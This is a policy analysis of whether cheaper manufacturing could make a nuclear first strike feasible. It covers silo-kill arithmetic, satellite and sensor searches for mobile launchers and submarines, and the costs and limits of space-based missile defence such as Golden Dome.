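An attacker could partly make up for the limits of a single cruise missile by firing several at each silo. Three Tomahawks, each with an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo, would together have a 99 per cent chance. But cruise missiles would take hours to reach silos deep inside Russia or China, and Snyder expects a large attack to be much easier to detect than a small one. The defender could also put soil, extra shielding or a cage of wires over the silo to slow the missile before it penetrates. Mass-produced cruise missiles are therefore most dangerous to a defender that cannot detect them in flight or will not launch until they land.

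### Strikes on a whole arsenal

The best-known recent calculation of a complete first strike is in *The End of MAD?* (Lieber and Press, 2006). They modelled an American attack on Russia, which they later called the hardest case for their argument because Russia had the largest arsenal after America's. They used the same kind of model that Cold War analysts had used to show that a disarming strike was impossible. Since then, American weapons had become more accurate and Russia's force had shrunk and decayed. With these changes included, they calculated that the United States could destroy Russia's long-range arsenal.

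This result assumes that Russia is caught by surprise. Lieber and Press say that a surprise attack on forces at peacetime readiness would have a reasonable chance of success, but that an attack on alerted forces would probably fail (quoted in Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?*, 2007). In peacetime, most mobile launchers sit in known garrisons and many submarines are in port. Pimpale's forecast of an AI-assisted strike relies on the same fact, since, as Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, tracking launchers matters only after they have dispersed. So the 2006 model mostly tests whether accurate warheads can destroy weapons whose locations the attacker already knows.

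According to the summary of Lieber and Press's 2017 work, plausible strikes could now eliminate even a large force, such as 200 hardened silos. If each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, firing one at each silo leaves 20 survivors on average, and firing two leaves two. Firing three at each silo gives about an 82 per cent chance of destroying all 200. That would take 600 warheads, well below the number the United States has deployed.

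Critics objected to both the method and the conclusion. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), a response on a website about Russian nuclear forces, called primacy a poorly defined and elusive goal and stressed that the claim was about destroying every single Russian launcher. *Beyond MAD* (Safranchuk 2006) reports that Russian commentators dismissed the argument as illogical and irresponsible, then speculated about why it had been published.

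Tom Sauer, a political scientist who contributed a letter to Lantis and colleagues, accepted that the American arsenal was far stronger but thought it made little difference. He argued that one accurate, invulnerable weapon is enough to deter, because no American interest at stake would justify losing a major city. On this view, deterrence still works even in a model where only one weapon out of hundreds survives. In the same exchange, Jeffrey Lantis wrote that American superiority had given Washington little leverage over Iran or North Korea. That is evidence about peacetime bargaining more than about whether a strike would succeed.

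Lieber and Press wrote in 2016 that their conversations with officials and officers had mostly strengthened their view. They also conceded that many countries could make their forces much harder to destroy, given enough time and motivation. So the disagreement is partly about how quickly defenders respond, which a calculation for a single day cannot show.

The simple arithmetic for 200 silos leaves out several problems that a real strike would face. If a tenth of missiles fail in flight, a 90 per cent chance of success per shot falls to 81 per cent, and two shots at each silo leave about seven silos intact instead of two. The CEP formula also assumes that shots scatter evenly around the target, but an error in the guidance or the map could shift them all to one side.

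A third difficulty for the attacker is fratricide, in which the blast and debris from one explosion destroy the next warhead to arrive. An attacker may have to leave a gap between shots at the same silo, and a missile that survived the first shot could be launched before the second. This makes cheap warheads less useful, since a state might own ten for each silo but be unable to land them all in time.

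The defender might also launch on warning. Fetter and Sankaran analyze a Russian attack on the missile base at Minot, North Dakota. To get all the missiles out in time, the president would have to give the order at least nine minutes before the warheads arrived. In an ordinary ballistic attack, radar would confirm the satellite warning early enough to leave about 14 minutes for the decision. Hypersonic glide vehicles approach lower in the atmosphere, so waiting for radar confirmation would leave only two minutes. Russia would need hundreds of these vehicles to threaten all 400 American silos, so faster production could shorten a rival's time to decide. But the United States could recover most of the lost time by accepting confirmation from a second set of satellites instead of radar.

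### China's new silos

In the 2007 exchange, Sauer put the Chinese arsenal at 80 to 130 weapons, of which only 30 could be used at intercontinental range. Suppose an attacker had located all 30 and fired two warheads at each, and each warhead had a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target. The attack would use 60 warheads and have about a 74 per cent chance of destroying all 30 weapons. The chance would be lower if some of the weapons were mobile or hidden.

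China has since built silos at three inland sites, and Snyder notes that their dimensions look similar to those of Russian silos. If China has built 300, firing two warheads at each would take 600 warheads and leave three silos intact on average, with about a 5 per cent chance of destroying them all. Firing four at each would raise that chance to 97 per cent, if every shot were independent, but it would take 1,200 warheads. That is about two-thirds of all the warheads the United States has deployed, and would leave few to deter Russia.

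China could leave some silos empty, because an attacker that could not tell which ones held missiles would have to strike them all. This favours the defender, since silos are much easier to build in quantity than nuclear warheads. The attacker would also have to deal with China's submarines and mobile launchers, and China could fire its silo missiles on warning of an attack.

### Finding mobile launchers

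Ordinary satellite cameras are poor at watching for missile trucks because they need daylight and a fairly clear sky. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that these conditions hold over land about 30 per cent of the time. Using 2021 weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, they found that all four would have been visible at once for only 64 hours that year.

Radar satellites can image the ground at night and through cloud. A synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected as the satellite moves, so a small antenna can produce a picture as sharp as a much larger one would. In a different mode, radar can pick out moving vehicles by the slight frequency shift in their echoes. This is harder from orbit, because the satellite's own speed shifts the frequency far more than a truck's does.

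In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers. Its most capable option had 21 satellites and would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to operate for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time, after an average delay of seven minutes. Raising coverage to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites, at roughly $1 billion for each additional one.

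Individual satellites have become much cheaper since then. The Finnish company ICEYE has launched 18 radar satellites that weigh 85 kilograms and cost $5 million to $10 million each. But each one can survey only about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as a satellite in the 2007 study. Matching its coverage would take about a hundred small satellites, which would cost $500 million to $1 billion. By this crude measure, which ignores inflation, the price of searching a given area has at best halved. The main advantages of small satellites are that they can be spread out to pass overhead more often and that a factory can produce them in series. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

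Mass production can make satellites much cheaper. Each communication satellite in the Iridium network of the late 1990s cost about $50 million, while SpaceX's Starlink satellites cost about $250,000 each and carry far more data. The price of launching a kilogram into low orbit has also fallen, from about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle to $1,500 on the Falcon Heavy rocket. If the cost of radar satellites fell similarly, a large power could probably afford near-continuous coverage.

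Even with perfect coverage, the attacker has to allow for the launcher driving on while the missile is in the air. Suppose the launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, the attacking missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and a blast of 5 psi will wreck the launcher. By the blast formula above, a 455-kiloton warhead produces that pressure out to about 3.2 kilometres. The last column divides the area the launcher could have reached by the area one warhead covers, without allowing for overlap.

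| Time between last look and launch of the attack | Distance the launcher could drive before impact | Area to cover | Warheads needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 minutes | 52 km | 8,500 km² | about 260 |
| 7 minutes | 25 km | 1,900 km² | about 60 |
| None (continuous tracking) | 20 km | 1,260 km² | about 40 |

Better satellites reduce the number of warheads needed per launcher from 260 to 40, but no further, because the launcher can still move during the missile's flight. If the launcher has to stay on a single road, six or seven warheads would cover the 40 kilometres of road it might be on. These results agree with Fetter and Sankaran's estimate of up to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that can use several roads or leave them. Attacking a hundred launchers that are free to roam would therefore take some 4,000 warheads, more than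 twice what any country has deployed.

An attacker could avoid the barrage by sending new target locations to missiles in flight. The United States has never fitted its nuclear missiles to receive such updates, for fear that an enemy might interfere with them or divert the warhead. Current warheads also cannot change course once the missile has released them, about ten minutes after launch. The attacker would therefore need a new type of missile. Better factories could build it more quickly, but its radio link could still be jammed.

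### Telling launchers from trucks

The attacker also has to pick the launchers out of an enormous number of pictures. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that even if software mistakes an ordinary vehicle for a launcher only once in 10,000 times, it could produce about 100 false targets for every real one, because there are so many other vehicles. No arsenal has enough warheads to attack all of these targets with 40 each.

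In a test reported in 2021, an experimental US Air Force image-recognition program did well on pictures of a single missile taken at an angle. When testers gave it pictures of several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time while reporting 90 per cent confidence. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so the result is a poor guide to current software, but an attacker would still need to know how its software performs against unfamiliar disguises.

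In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on hiding a mobile missile in a vehicle that looked exactly like a common articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Hundreds of thousands of these lorries were on Soviet roads, and even the sharpest satellite picture could not have shown which ones carried missiles. Defenders can also jam radar, use radar-absorbing materials, or hide a command post's radio signals among those of hundreds of cheap decoy transmitters.

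Researchers have also learned to alter images so slightly that a person sees no difference but recognition software gives the wrong answer. An alteration designed for one program often fools others, so a defender may not need to know which program the attacker uses. In 2020 one team defeated 13 recently proposed methods of protecting software from such alterations, but it did not find a single technique that defeats every method. Most experiments also use digital images rather than real vehicles, so neither side could be sure whether a disguise would work. This uncertainty hurts the attacker more because it has to find nearly every launcher on the first attempt.

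The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) points out that mobile missiles and the systems that hunt them evolve together. A model with better satellites but unchanged launchers will therefore exaggerate the danger to the missiles. The model may still be accurate for a few years if the attacker can build satellites faster than the defender can build disguises for its launchers.

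### Finding submarines

Navies hunt submarines mainly by listening for them. The online essay *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?* explains that differences in the ocean's temperature, saltiness and pressure bend sound waves, which makes it hard to work out where a noise came from. It also argues that advances in remote sensing may be catching up with quiet submarines. Better processing could extract more from faint sounds, but navies keep building quieter submarines, which leave less sound to detect. Analysts have therefore looked for other signs of a submarine's presence.

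A moving submarine raises very small waves on the surface. Fetter and Sankaran report that a fast submarine at shallow depth produces waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to point its sharpest beam. When the satellite scans a wide area, its resolution is about ten times worse. A missile submarine also does not need to go fast or stay shallow. At 5 knots and a depth of 100 metres, it would leave no detectable waves, however many satellites were searching.

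Submarines' steel hulls also disturb the Earth's magnetic field. Navies reduce this effect, probably by 95 to 99 per cent, and ordinary magnetic sensors can detect what remains from a few hundred metres away. Quantum sensors use atoms or superconducting circuits, which are extremely sensitive to small disturbances. One of the oldest kinds is about 1,000 times as sensitive as an ordinary sensor, but it reaches only ten times as far, to a few kilometres, because a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance. A sensor at the theoretical limit of sensitivity might reach ten kilometres.

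Those ranges also assume that the sensor can distinguish the submarine's signal from natural changes in the Earth's magnetic field, which are many times stronger. Engineers can cancel some of this noise by comparing readings from several sensors, but this would be much harder on a small drone at sea for months, without an expert on hand, than in a laboratory.

Fetter and Sankaran then estimate how many sensors it would take to search for American missile submarines, which can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and still reach targets in Russia. If each sensor could reliably detect a submarine five kilometres away, watching the whole area continuously would require millions of floating platforms. Scanning it once a day would take 10,000 aerial drones or 100,000 underwater ones, always in operation. These figures are comparable to the numbers of commercial aircraft in the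 air and ships at sea at any moment.

Cheap mass production could make a large fleet of underwater drones affordable for a superpower. If each drone with its sensor cost $100,000, a purely illustrative price, 100,000 of them would cost $10 billion. However, a daily scan would only show where each submarine had been at some point in the past day. A submarine moving at 5 knots can travel about 220 kilometres in 24 hours, so a day after being detected it could be anywhere in an area larger than Greece.

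A drone that found a submarine would therefore have to follow it until the attack. Fetter and Sankaran think this would require a nuclear-powered drone, because nothing else could match a missile submarine's speed and endurance. Such a drone would be far more expensive and much harder to mass-produce than a simple floating sensor. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested a long-range underwater drone called Manta Ray at sea in 2024, but no one has shown that such a vehicle can trail a missile submarine.

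Submarines are easier to detect in narrow waters. A line of magnetic sensors with a range of a few kilometres could detect submarines passing through the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, even if they were too quiet to hear. Such a line would be a greater threat to a navy whose submarines must pass through straits than to one with open ocean outside its ports.

Other quantum sensors look less useful. A device that measures tiny changes in gravity might detect a missile submarine at about 300 metres, and the crew could do very little to hide from it, but that range is too short for a wide search. Lidar, which works like radar but uses laser light, is limited underwater because water absorbs light. One study estimated that a quantum version could detect an underwater target 70 metres further away than an ordinary one of the same, very low power. Using a more powerful ordinary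 laser would be an easier way to extend the range.

In *Schrodinger's Technology Is Here and Not*, Lindsay Rand (2023) surveyed laboratory prototypes and theoretical work to estimate what quantum sensing could add over the following ten years. Rand concluded that it would improve both submarine detection and missile accuracy gradually rather than revolutionize them. Fetter and Sankaran reach much the same view of submarine detection, but they take their magnetic detection ranges from Rand's calculations, so the two assessments are not independent.

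Fetter and Sankaran are more optimistic about navigation. Quantum instruments that track a vehicle's own movements could become practical within 10 to 20 years, and an enemy could not jam them. If engineers made these instruments small enough to fit in a warhead that could steer during descent, the warhead might land within a few metres of its target. A tenfold gain in accuracy lets an attacker use a warhead a thousand times less powerful. They estimate that this could reduce the deaths from an attack on American silos from between one and seven million to between 10,000 and 40,000. Greater accuracy would not help an attacker find submarines, but it might make a first strike easier for leaders to contemplate. A full attack would still kill several million people, because bomber bases and deep command posts would require large warheads.

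### What cheaper production would change

The parts of a first strike differ greatly in how much they would gain from better factories.

| Input | What cheap mass production offers | What still limits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear warheads | Cheaper missiles, casings and fuzes | Plutonium and uranium, and fratricide |
| Conventional cruise missiles | Many more shots at each silo | Jamming, air defences and hours of flight |
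| Radar satellites | More frequent looks at each road | Image analysis, and the time missiles take to arrive |
| Recognising launchers | Very little | Software, and secrecy about the defender's disguises |
| Ocean drones | A larger area searched each day | Detection range, false alarms, and power for trailing |
| Magnetic sensors | More sensors at a lower price | Natural noise, and a signal that fades with the cube of distance |
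| Warhead accuracy | Wider use of the best components | Navigation physics and flight testing |

Advanced manufacturing would most benefit satellites, drones and conventional missiles, all of which appear in the most alarming scenarios. A state with far better factories than its rivals could plausibly search the roads for mobile missiles, or the ocean for submarines, on a scale that nobody can afford today. Better factories would not make a missile's 30-minute flight any shorter or a submarine's weak magnetic field any stronger. The state might shorten the flight by basing weapons closer to the target, but it would then have to hide them or explain why they were there.

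The defender can also manufacture countermeasures, and several are cheaper than what they counter. Under the assumptions above, the attacker needs about 40 more warheads for each additional launcher that can leave the road. If each launcher had five decoys that the attacker could not distinguish from it, this would rise to 240. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys could accompany each submarine. Some could imitate the submarine, while others could produce stronger, changing fields that drown out its signal.

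Making submarines harder to detect helps in a similar way. If better treatment removed 99 per cent of a submarine's magnetic field instead of 95, a given sensor's detection range would fall by about 40 per cent, and the attacker would need nearly three times as many platforms to watch the same ocean. However, refitting a submarine takes time in a shipyard, and a navy with only a few submarines might have to bring them into port, where they are easy to destroy.

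Defenders can keep some of these measures secret. Fetter and Sankaran note that a country may never practise with its full set of decoys and jammers in peacetime, so an attacker could not train its software against them. A disarming strike would leave the attacker no time to correct its software even once, whereas in a long conventional war it could learn from its mistakes. During the 1991 Gulf War, for example, American engineers had to change the Patriot missile defence's software 11 times because incoming Iraqi missiles broke up in flight and confused it.

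## Engineering and cost studies of missile defence

If a first strike left some of the enemy's missiles intact, the attacker would have to shoot them down after launch. American interceptors have destroyed test warheads in space, but stopping a real attack would take far more interceptors than any country has built. Cheaper production would therefore help an attacker most directly in missile defence. The United States has spent more than $400 billion on missile defence since 1957. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by an American Physical Society panel of physicists and engineers, concludes that none of the resulting systems has proved effective against a realistic attack by long-range missiles.

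### Boost, midcourse and terminal interception

The boost phase, when the missile's engines are still burning, lasts three to five minutes on current missiles. The exhaust is easy to see, and a single hit can stop every warhead because the missile has not yet released them. But an interceptor fired from land, sea or air usually has to start within about 500 kilometres of where it will meet the missile. Silos deep inside Russia or China are too far from the sea for that, so the interceptors would have to be in orbit.

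In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. This leaves time for more than one shot, and the interceptors can be launched from the territory they protect. The United States has 44 of them, 40 in Alaska and four in California. But space has no air to slow light objects, so a decoy balloon follows the same path as a warhead.

The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, less than a minute before it reaches its target. Air resistance strips away light decoys, but only in the last ten seconds or so. Interceptors have to be very close to the target, so each battery can protect only one city or base.

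### Why orbiting interceptors must be numerous

A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, so it cannot stay above a missile base. At any moment, nearly all the interceptors in a constellation are too far from a given base to stop a missile launched there. The absentee ratio can be expressed as the number of interceptors that must be in orbit for each one within reach of a launch site.

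Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculated the ratio with a model that the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published in 1990. It compares the area over which the satellites are spread with the area that one interceptor can reach in time:

N = M × 4R² × sin(L) / (v × t + p)²

N is the number of interceptors in orbit, M is the number of missiles launched together, and R is the Earth's radius. L is the highest latitude the constellation must cover, v is the interceptor's speed, and p is the radius of the launch area. The time t is how long the missile keeps burning after the defence has detected the launch and fired.

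One case is a North Korean base with four mobile missiles that burn for 100 seconds. No North Korean missile burns out that quickly, but the figure is meant to show how much burn time matters. If detection and decision take 30 seconds, an interceptor has 70 seconds left. At four kilometres a second it can travel 280 kilometres, so it covers a circle of about 246,000 square kilometres. The satellites are spread over a belt of about 348 million square kilometres, between 42.9 degrees north and 42.9 degrees south. Only about one in 1,410 is within reach of the base at any moment, so stopping four missiles takes about 5,650 satellites.

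Because the formula squares time, even small delays add many interceptors. The same defence needs 3,830 interceptors if detection and decision take 15 seconds, and 9,141 if they take 45 seconds. The table gives the results for three threats, assuming 30 seconds for detection and decision and one shot at each missile.

| Threat | Missiles | Time from launch to last useful intercept | Interceptors in orbit | Initial cost |
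| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North Korean base, fast-burning missiles | 4 | 100 seconds | 5,646 | $24 billion |
| Chinese silo field at Hami | 110 | 190 seconds | 27,319 | $118 billion |
| Russian silo field at Dombarovsky, Sarmat missiles | 34 | 345 seconds | 2,646 | $11 billion |

The formula gives a surprisingly low figure for the Russian field, 2,646 interceptors. Sarmat's liquid-fuelled engines burn for about 245 seconds, and the model allows another 100 seconds while the missile releases its warheads, although it would release some of them before the 100 seconds were up. Russia could respond by shortening the burn. In 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin suggested that the Soviet Union could give up some payload for a burn of only 100 seconds. With 34 such missiles in the same silos, the formula gives about 41,000 interceptors, although each missile would carry fewer warheads.

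### The American Physical Society's estimates

The American Physical Society's panel considered only North Korea, over the next 15 years, and left out multiple and manoeuvring warheads. It asked what would be needed to stop either one missile or ten launched in quick succession. The liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for about 289 seconds, and the newer, solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 for about 170.

| Attack | Interceptors if they fire almost automatically | Interceptors with 30 seconds to decide |
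| --- | --- | --- |
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These figures are minimums because they assume that every interceptor works and that North Korea uses no countermeasures, and they leave Alaska and some northern cities undefended. They are still well above the simpler formula's results. For a single Hwasong-18 and an automatic response, the formula gives just under 500 interceptors, while the panel calculated that 1,600 were needed. One reason is that the panel required at least one interceptor to be within reach at every moment, while the formula divides one area by another and so provides one only on average.

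The panel put the initial cost of the 5,500 interceptors at $100 billion to $180 billion. It took its prices from a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which estimated $19 million to $32 million a tonne for the hardware and $13 million to $22 million a tonne for launching it. At the Falcon Heavy's more recent launch price of about $1.4 million a tonne, the total would fall to between $67 billion and $110 billion, nearly all of it for hardware.

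Mass production might reduce the hardware cost too. The panel cited about $3 million a tonne for SpaceX's Starlink satellites, including launch. At that price the 5,500 interceptors would cost about $10 billion. But a Starlink satellite does not have to hit an accelerating missile, and SpaceX can tolerate some failures. The panel knew of no Pentagon programme that had achieved commercial savings of this kind on a whole system.

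### The Congressional Budget Office's estimates

In a letter to two senators in May 2025, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) found that lower launch prices could cut earlier cost estimates for orbiting interceptors by up to 40 per cent, C4ISRNET (2025) reported. The CBO also warned that a defence against Russia and China as well as North Korea would need many more interceptors. It estimated that the space layer would cost $160 billion to $542 billion over 20 years, according to Trimble's *CBO Estimates Half-Trillion Bill For Golden Dome Space Layer*.

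A year later, CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimated that a complete national system would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. That covers four layers of interceptors, along with sensors and communications. The Pentagon had not published its own design, so CBO created one that would do roughly what President Trump had ordered.

The space layer accounts for $743 billion of CBO's $1.2 trillion estimate for Golden Dome. Its 7,800 satellites could engage ten missiles at once. In CBO's example, two interceptors are fired at each missile, so 20 satellites, or one in 390, must always be within reach. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the details. Each satellite would cost $22 million on average. Launch makes up less than 5 per cent of the total because CBO assumed a future price of $500 a kilogram.

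The satellites would also need frequent replacement. To reach a missile in time, they must orbit at about 300 to 500 kilometres, where traces of air drag them down within about five years. Keeping 7,800 in orbit would require nearly 1,600 replacements a year, and some 30,000 satellites over two decades. Cheaper production would lower the cost, but replacements would be needed for as long as the system operated. Jeffrey Lewis, one of Lair's co-authors, told Scientific American that the need for thousands of satellites was the "killer argument" against orbiting interceptors in the 1980s. Such numbers are now plausible, since Starlink has more than 10,000 satellites in orbit.

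The price of each interceptor is much less certain than the number of interceptors. Lair and colleagues used $1.3 million, plus about $3 million for launch, and call this an extreme low estimate. It comes from the plans for Brilliant Pebbles, an American scheme of the late 1980s whose interceptors were expected to weigh about 45 kilograms each. Lair and colleagues used a method developed by the physicist David Wright to estimate that the whole satellite would weigh 715 kilograms. The SM-3 Block IIA, an interceptor the US Navy already fires from ships, costs almost $30 million, so CBO's estimate of $22 million is not obviously too high.

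CBO may have assumed too fast a response. Lair and colleagues infer that it allowed only about 15 seconds between launch and response, which would leave no time for anyone to make a decision and might lead the system to attack a peaceful space launch. Tom Karako, a missile defence specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, stressed to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that CBO had to assume the number and type of interceptors. He credited it for admitting that it did not know what the real system would cost.

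### Golden Dome

In January 2025, Trump ordered Golden Dome, a defence against missile attacks from any country, including Russia and China, with interceptors in orbit. That May, he said it would cost $175 billion and be complete within three years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has since raised the figure to $185 billion over ten years.

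CBO's estimate is more than six times as high as the Pentagon's, though it covers twice as many years and probably more equipment. Guetlein told lawmakers that outside analysts take the cost of an old system and multiply it, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). This complaint is hard to check because the Pentagon has refused CBO's requests for briefings. At CBO's price, the first 7,800 satellites alone would cost about $172 billion, so the Pentagon must be planning for far fewer interceptors or far cheaper ones, or paying for some of them from another budget.

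On 17 September 2026 Guetlein described narrower aims than those in the order. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the priority is now to stop an attack by a "rogue nation" or a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The first stage, due by 2028, would mostly connect existing equipment. The second, due by 2035, would add new technologies such as directed-energy weapons.

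Twelve companies are competing for $3.2 billion in prizes to develop the orbiting interceptors. By August 2026 they had passed ground tests, and flight tests should begin in 2027. Each team that passes the next stage will receive $126 million, and the first will get another $40 million. The Pentagon would award contracts for a full constellation later, if it judges one feasible. Guetlein has conceded that the interceptors may be too expensive to build, according to Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026).

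Congress provided $5.6 billion for the interceptors in July 2025, as part of $24 billion in extra missile defence funding. Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026) reported in August that the Golden Dome programme had already committed 90% of its funding. Trump asked for another $18 billion for 2027, but in September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, indicated that Congress was unlikely to provide it. In *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (Waterman, 2026), a former defence official doubted that the programme would survive a change of president.

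### Facing a weakened retaliation

CBO expects that Russia or China could overwhelm its notional system with their current forces. After an American first strike, however, the system would face only the surviving missiles. The American Physical Society's panel warned that American midcourse interceptors, including those on ships, could come to outnumber the Chinese missiles likely to survive such a strike. In the panel's view, this gives China a reason to build more missiles.

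If 30 missiles survive, as in the earlier worked example, engaging all 30 at once would take 23,400 satellites, because CBO's constellation has 780 for each missile it can engage. At $22 million each, they would cost about $515 billion to put in orbit. At a tenth of that price, they would cost about $51 billion, less than the $68 billion that Trump requested for regular missile defence spending in 2027. A rich country could afford that, though a few missiles would probably still get through.

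The surviving missiles might also be easier to stop if their crews could not coordinate. The panel calculated that fresh interceptors move into place over a launch site in about 200 seconds. A constellation built to stop one missile could therefore, in principle, engage a long series of them if they were launched more than 200 seconds apart. An attack on the command network might spread out the launches in this way, unless the crews had agreed beforehand on a time to fire.

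Submarines make missile defence harder. Interceptors in orbits tilted less than 45 degrees to the equator could not reach missiles launched from Russia's present sites or from a submarine in the Arctic. By the formula, covering the whole globe takes about 40 per cent more satellites than covering only latitudes below 45 degrees.

### The cost-exchange ratio and Nitze's test

The cost-exchange ratio is the amount a defender must spend to offset each dollar an attacker spends on additional weapons. If the attacker buys one more missile for $20 million and the defender must spend $200 million to stop it, the ratio is 10. In 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Ronald Reagan, made this ratio part of a test for any missile defence. The defence had to be able to survive an attack, and expanding it had to cost less than adding enough missiles to overcome the expansion. The second condition requires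 a ratio below 1 for the next missile, regardless of what either side has already spent.

Canavan and Teller argued in 1990 that Brilliant Pebbles would pass. They assumed that the defence would have 600 seconds to stop a Soviet SS-18 missile before it had released all its warheads. Lair and colleagues studied a space rocket built on the same missile and worked out that the missile's engines burn for only 245 to 264 seconds. If detection and decision take 30 seconds, cutting the available time from 600 seconds to 250 makes the required constellation more than six times as large.

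The American Physical Society's panel estimated that stopping one more North Korean missile would cost about 1,000 times as much as the missile, though its own figures give a ratio of roughly 500 to 900. It priced the missile at $20 million, based on the American Minuteman III, a design more than 50 years old. A modern missile with a new warhead would probably cost more, but the price would have to be hundreds of times higher for the missile to cost as much as stopping it.

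The next table applies the same $20 million missile cost to the other two studies. CBO's figures are based on two shots at each missile, while Lair and colleagues' are based on one shot and very cheap interceptors. The last column shows the result if the full cost of an interceptor in orbit, including launch, falls tenfold while the missile still costs $20 million.

| Study and threat | Interceptors per extra missile | Cost of each in orbit | Ratio now | Ratio if only the shield becomes ten times cheaper |
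| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBO, ten missiles | 780 | $22 million | 860 | 86 |
| Lair and colleagues, fast-burning North Korean missile | 1,410 | $4.3 million | 300 | 30 |
| Lair and colleagues, Chinese silo missile | 250 | $4.3 million | 53 | 5 |
| Lair and colleagues, Sarmat | 78 | $4.3 million | 17 | 1.7 |

With a tenfold advantage, the shield still fails Nitze's test in every row, though only narrowly against Sarmat. A missile that size surely costs well over $20 million, so the shield might pass in that case until Russia switched to faster-burning missiles. To pass against the threat CBO considered, the shield's owner would need interceptors almost a thousand times cheaper.

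If both sides get the better factories, the ratios return to their original values. Stopping the extra Chinese missile would cost about $107 million instead of $1.07 billion, but the missile would cost $2 million instead of $20 million, so the ratio would still be 53. The shield's owner would keep part of the advantage if some of the missile's cost could not fall. Suppose $5 million of the $20 million pays for plutonium and other things that better factories do not make cheaper. The missile would then cost $6.5 million, and the ratio would be about 16.

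Nitze's test also assumes an arms race in which the rival has time to respond. A shield with a poor cost ratio could still be dangerous for a few years if its owner built it faster than the rival could add missiles. The American Physical Society's panel assumed that a constellation would take a decade or more to design and build, which would give a rival plenty of time. Much faster factories could shorten that period, but the system would still need testing.

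### Decoys

Cheaper interceptors are much less useful if they target the wrong objects. Aluminium-coated balloons can look like warheads to radar and infrared sensors, and a country can also make a warhead look like a decoy by hiding it inside a balloon. The interceptor's sensor detects only points of light until a few seconds before impact. The United States plans to fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead, so its present 44 could engage about ten objects.

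The United States is developing the Next Generation Interceptor for this system. In 2021 the Pentagon's cost office estimated that development and ten test interceptors would cost $13.1 billion, and 21 operational interceptors another $2.3 billion, according to the Arms Control Association's *New ICBM Interceptor to Cost $18 Billion*. That averages $498 million per interceptor including development, but each additional operational interceptor would cost only about $110 million. Better factories would mainly reduce the smaller figure, while a longer production run would spread the development cost over more interceptors.

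Four of these interceptors would cost $440 million. If production made them ten times cheaper, engaging one warhead would cost $44 million. But if the rival added ten balloons that the defence could not distinguish from the warhead, the defence would have to engage all 11 objects, which would cost $484 million, more than engaging the warhead alone at the original price.

Better sensors might help more than extra interceptors. In 2012 the National Academies proposed using several radars and infrared sensors to track warheads and decoy balloons throughout their flight, since the two may move or cool differently. Factories could make such sensors in large numbers, but the rival could make each balloon slightly different, so that no single pattern identified the warhead.

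Interception in the boost phase avoids the decoy balloons because the missile has not released them yet. A rival could instead launch cheap decoy rockets alongside the real missiles or program the missiles to swerve. Either would use up interceptors, and only a few are close enough to reach the missiles at any moment.

### Attacks on the shield

Only about 20 of the 7,800 satellites in CBO's constellation would be in position to stop an attack from a given site at any one time, which makes the constellation easier to break through. A rival could destroy those 20 with anti-satellite weapons and launch through the gap in the minutes before others arrived. It might also attack the first satellites as they went up, before the constellation was complete.

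Midcourse defence depends on a small number of large radars, some within range of short-range missiles. A nuclear explosion in space can also blind the radars. The panel describes a one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up that would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide. The main American tracking radars could not follow objects inside or behind the cloud. Radars that use shorter wavelengths would do better but would still have trouble distinguishing warheads from decoys. Cheaper production would let a country build spare radars, which would help against missile attacks on radars but not against a cloud that blocks all of them.

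### Tests and combat

The existing midcourse system destroyed its target in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024. Only two of the 20 tests used a target with the range of a real intercontinental missile. In every successful test, the organisers had chosen a time when the sun lit the target brightly. Any decoys in those successful tests were much brighter or dimmer than the warhead, and the organisers had programmed the interceptor to expect this difference. No test has involved several missiles at once.

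Each test of the midcourse system costs $200 million to $300 million, so cheaper targets and interceptors would allow more tests. The system has averaged less than one test a year, while the United States test-fires its Trident submarine missile about five times a year. But even with frequent tests, the United States could not learn which decoys a rival had kept secret, and safety rules prevent the Pentagon from flying targets along the full path of a real attack.

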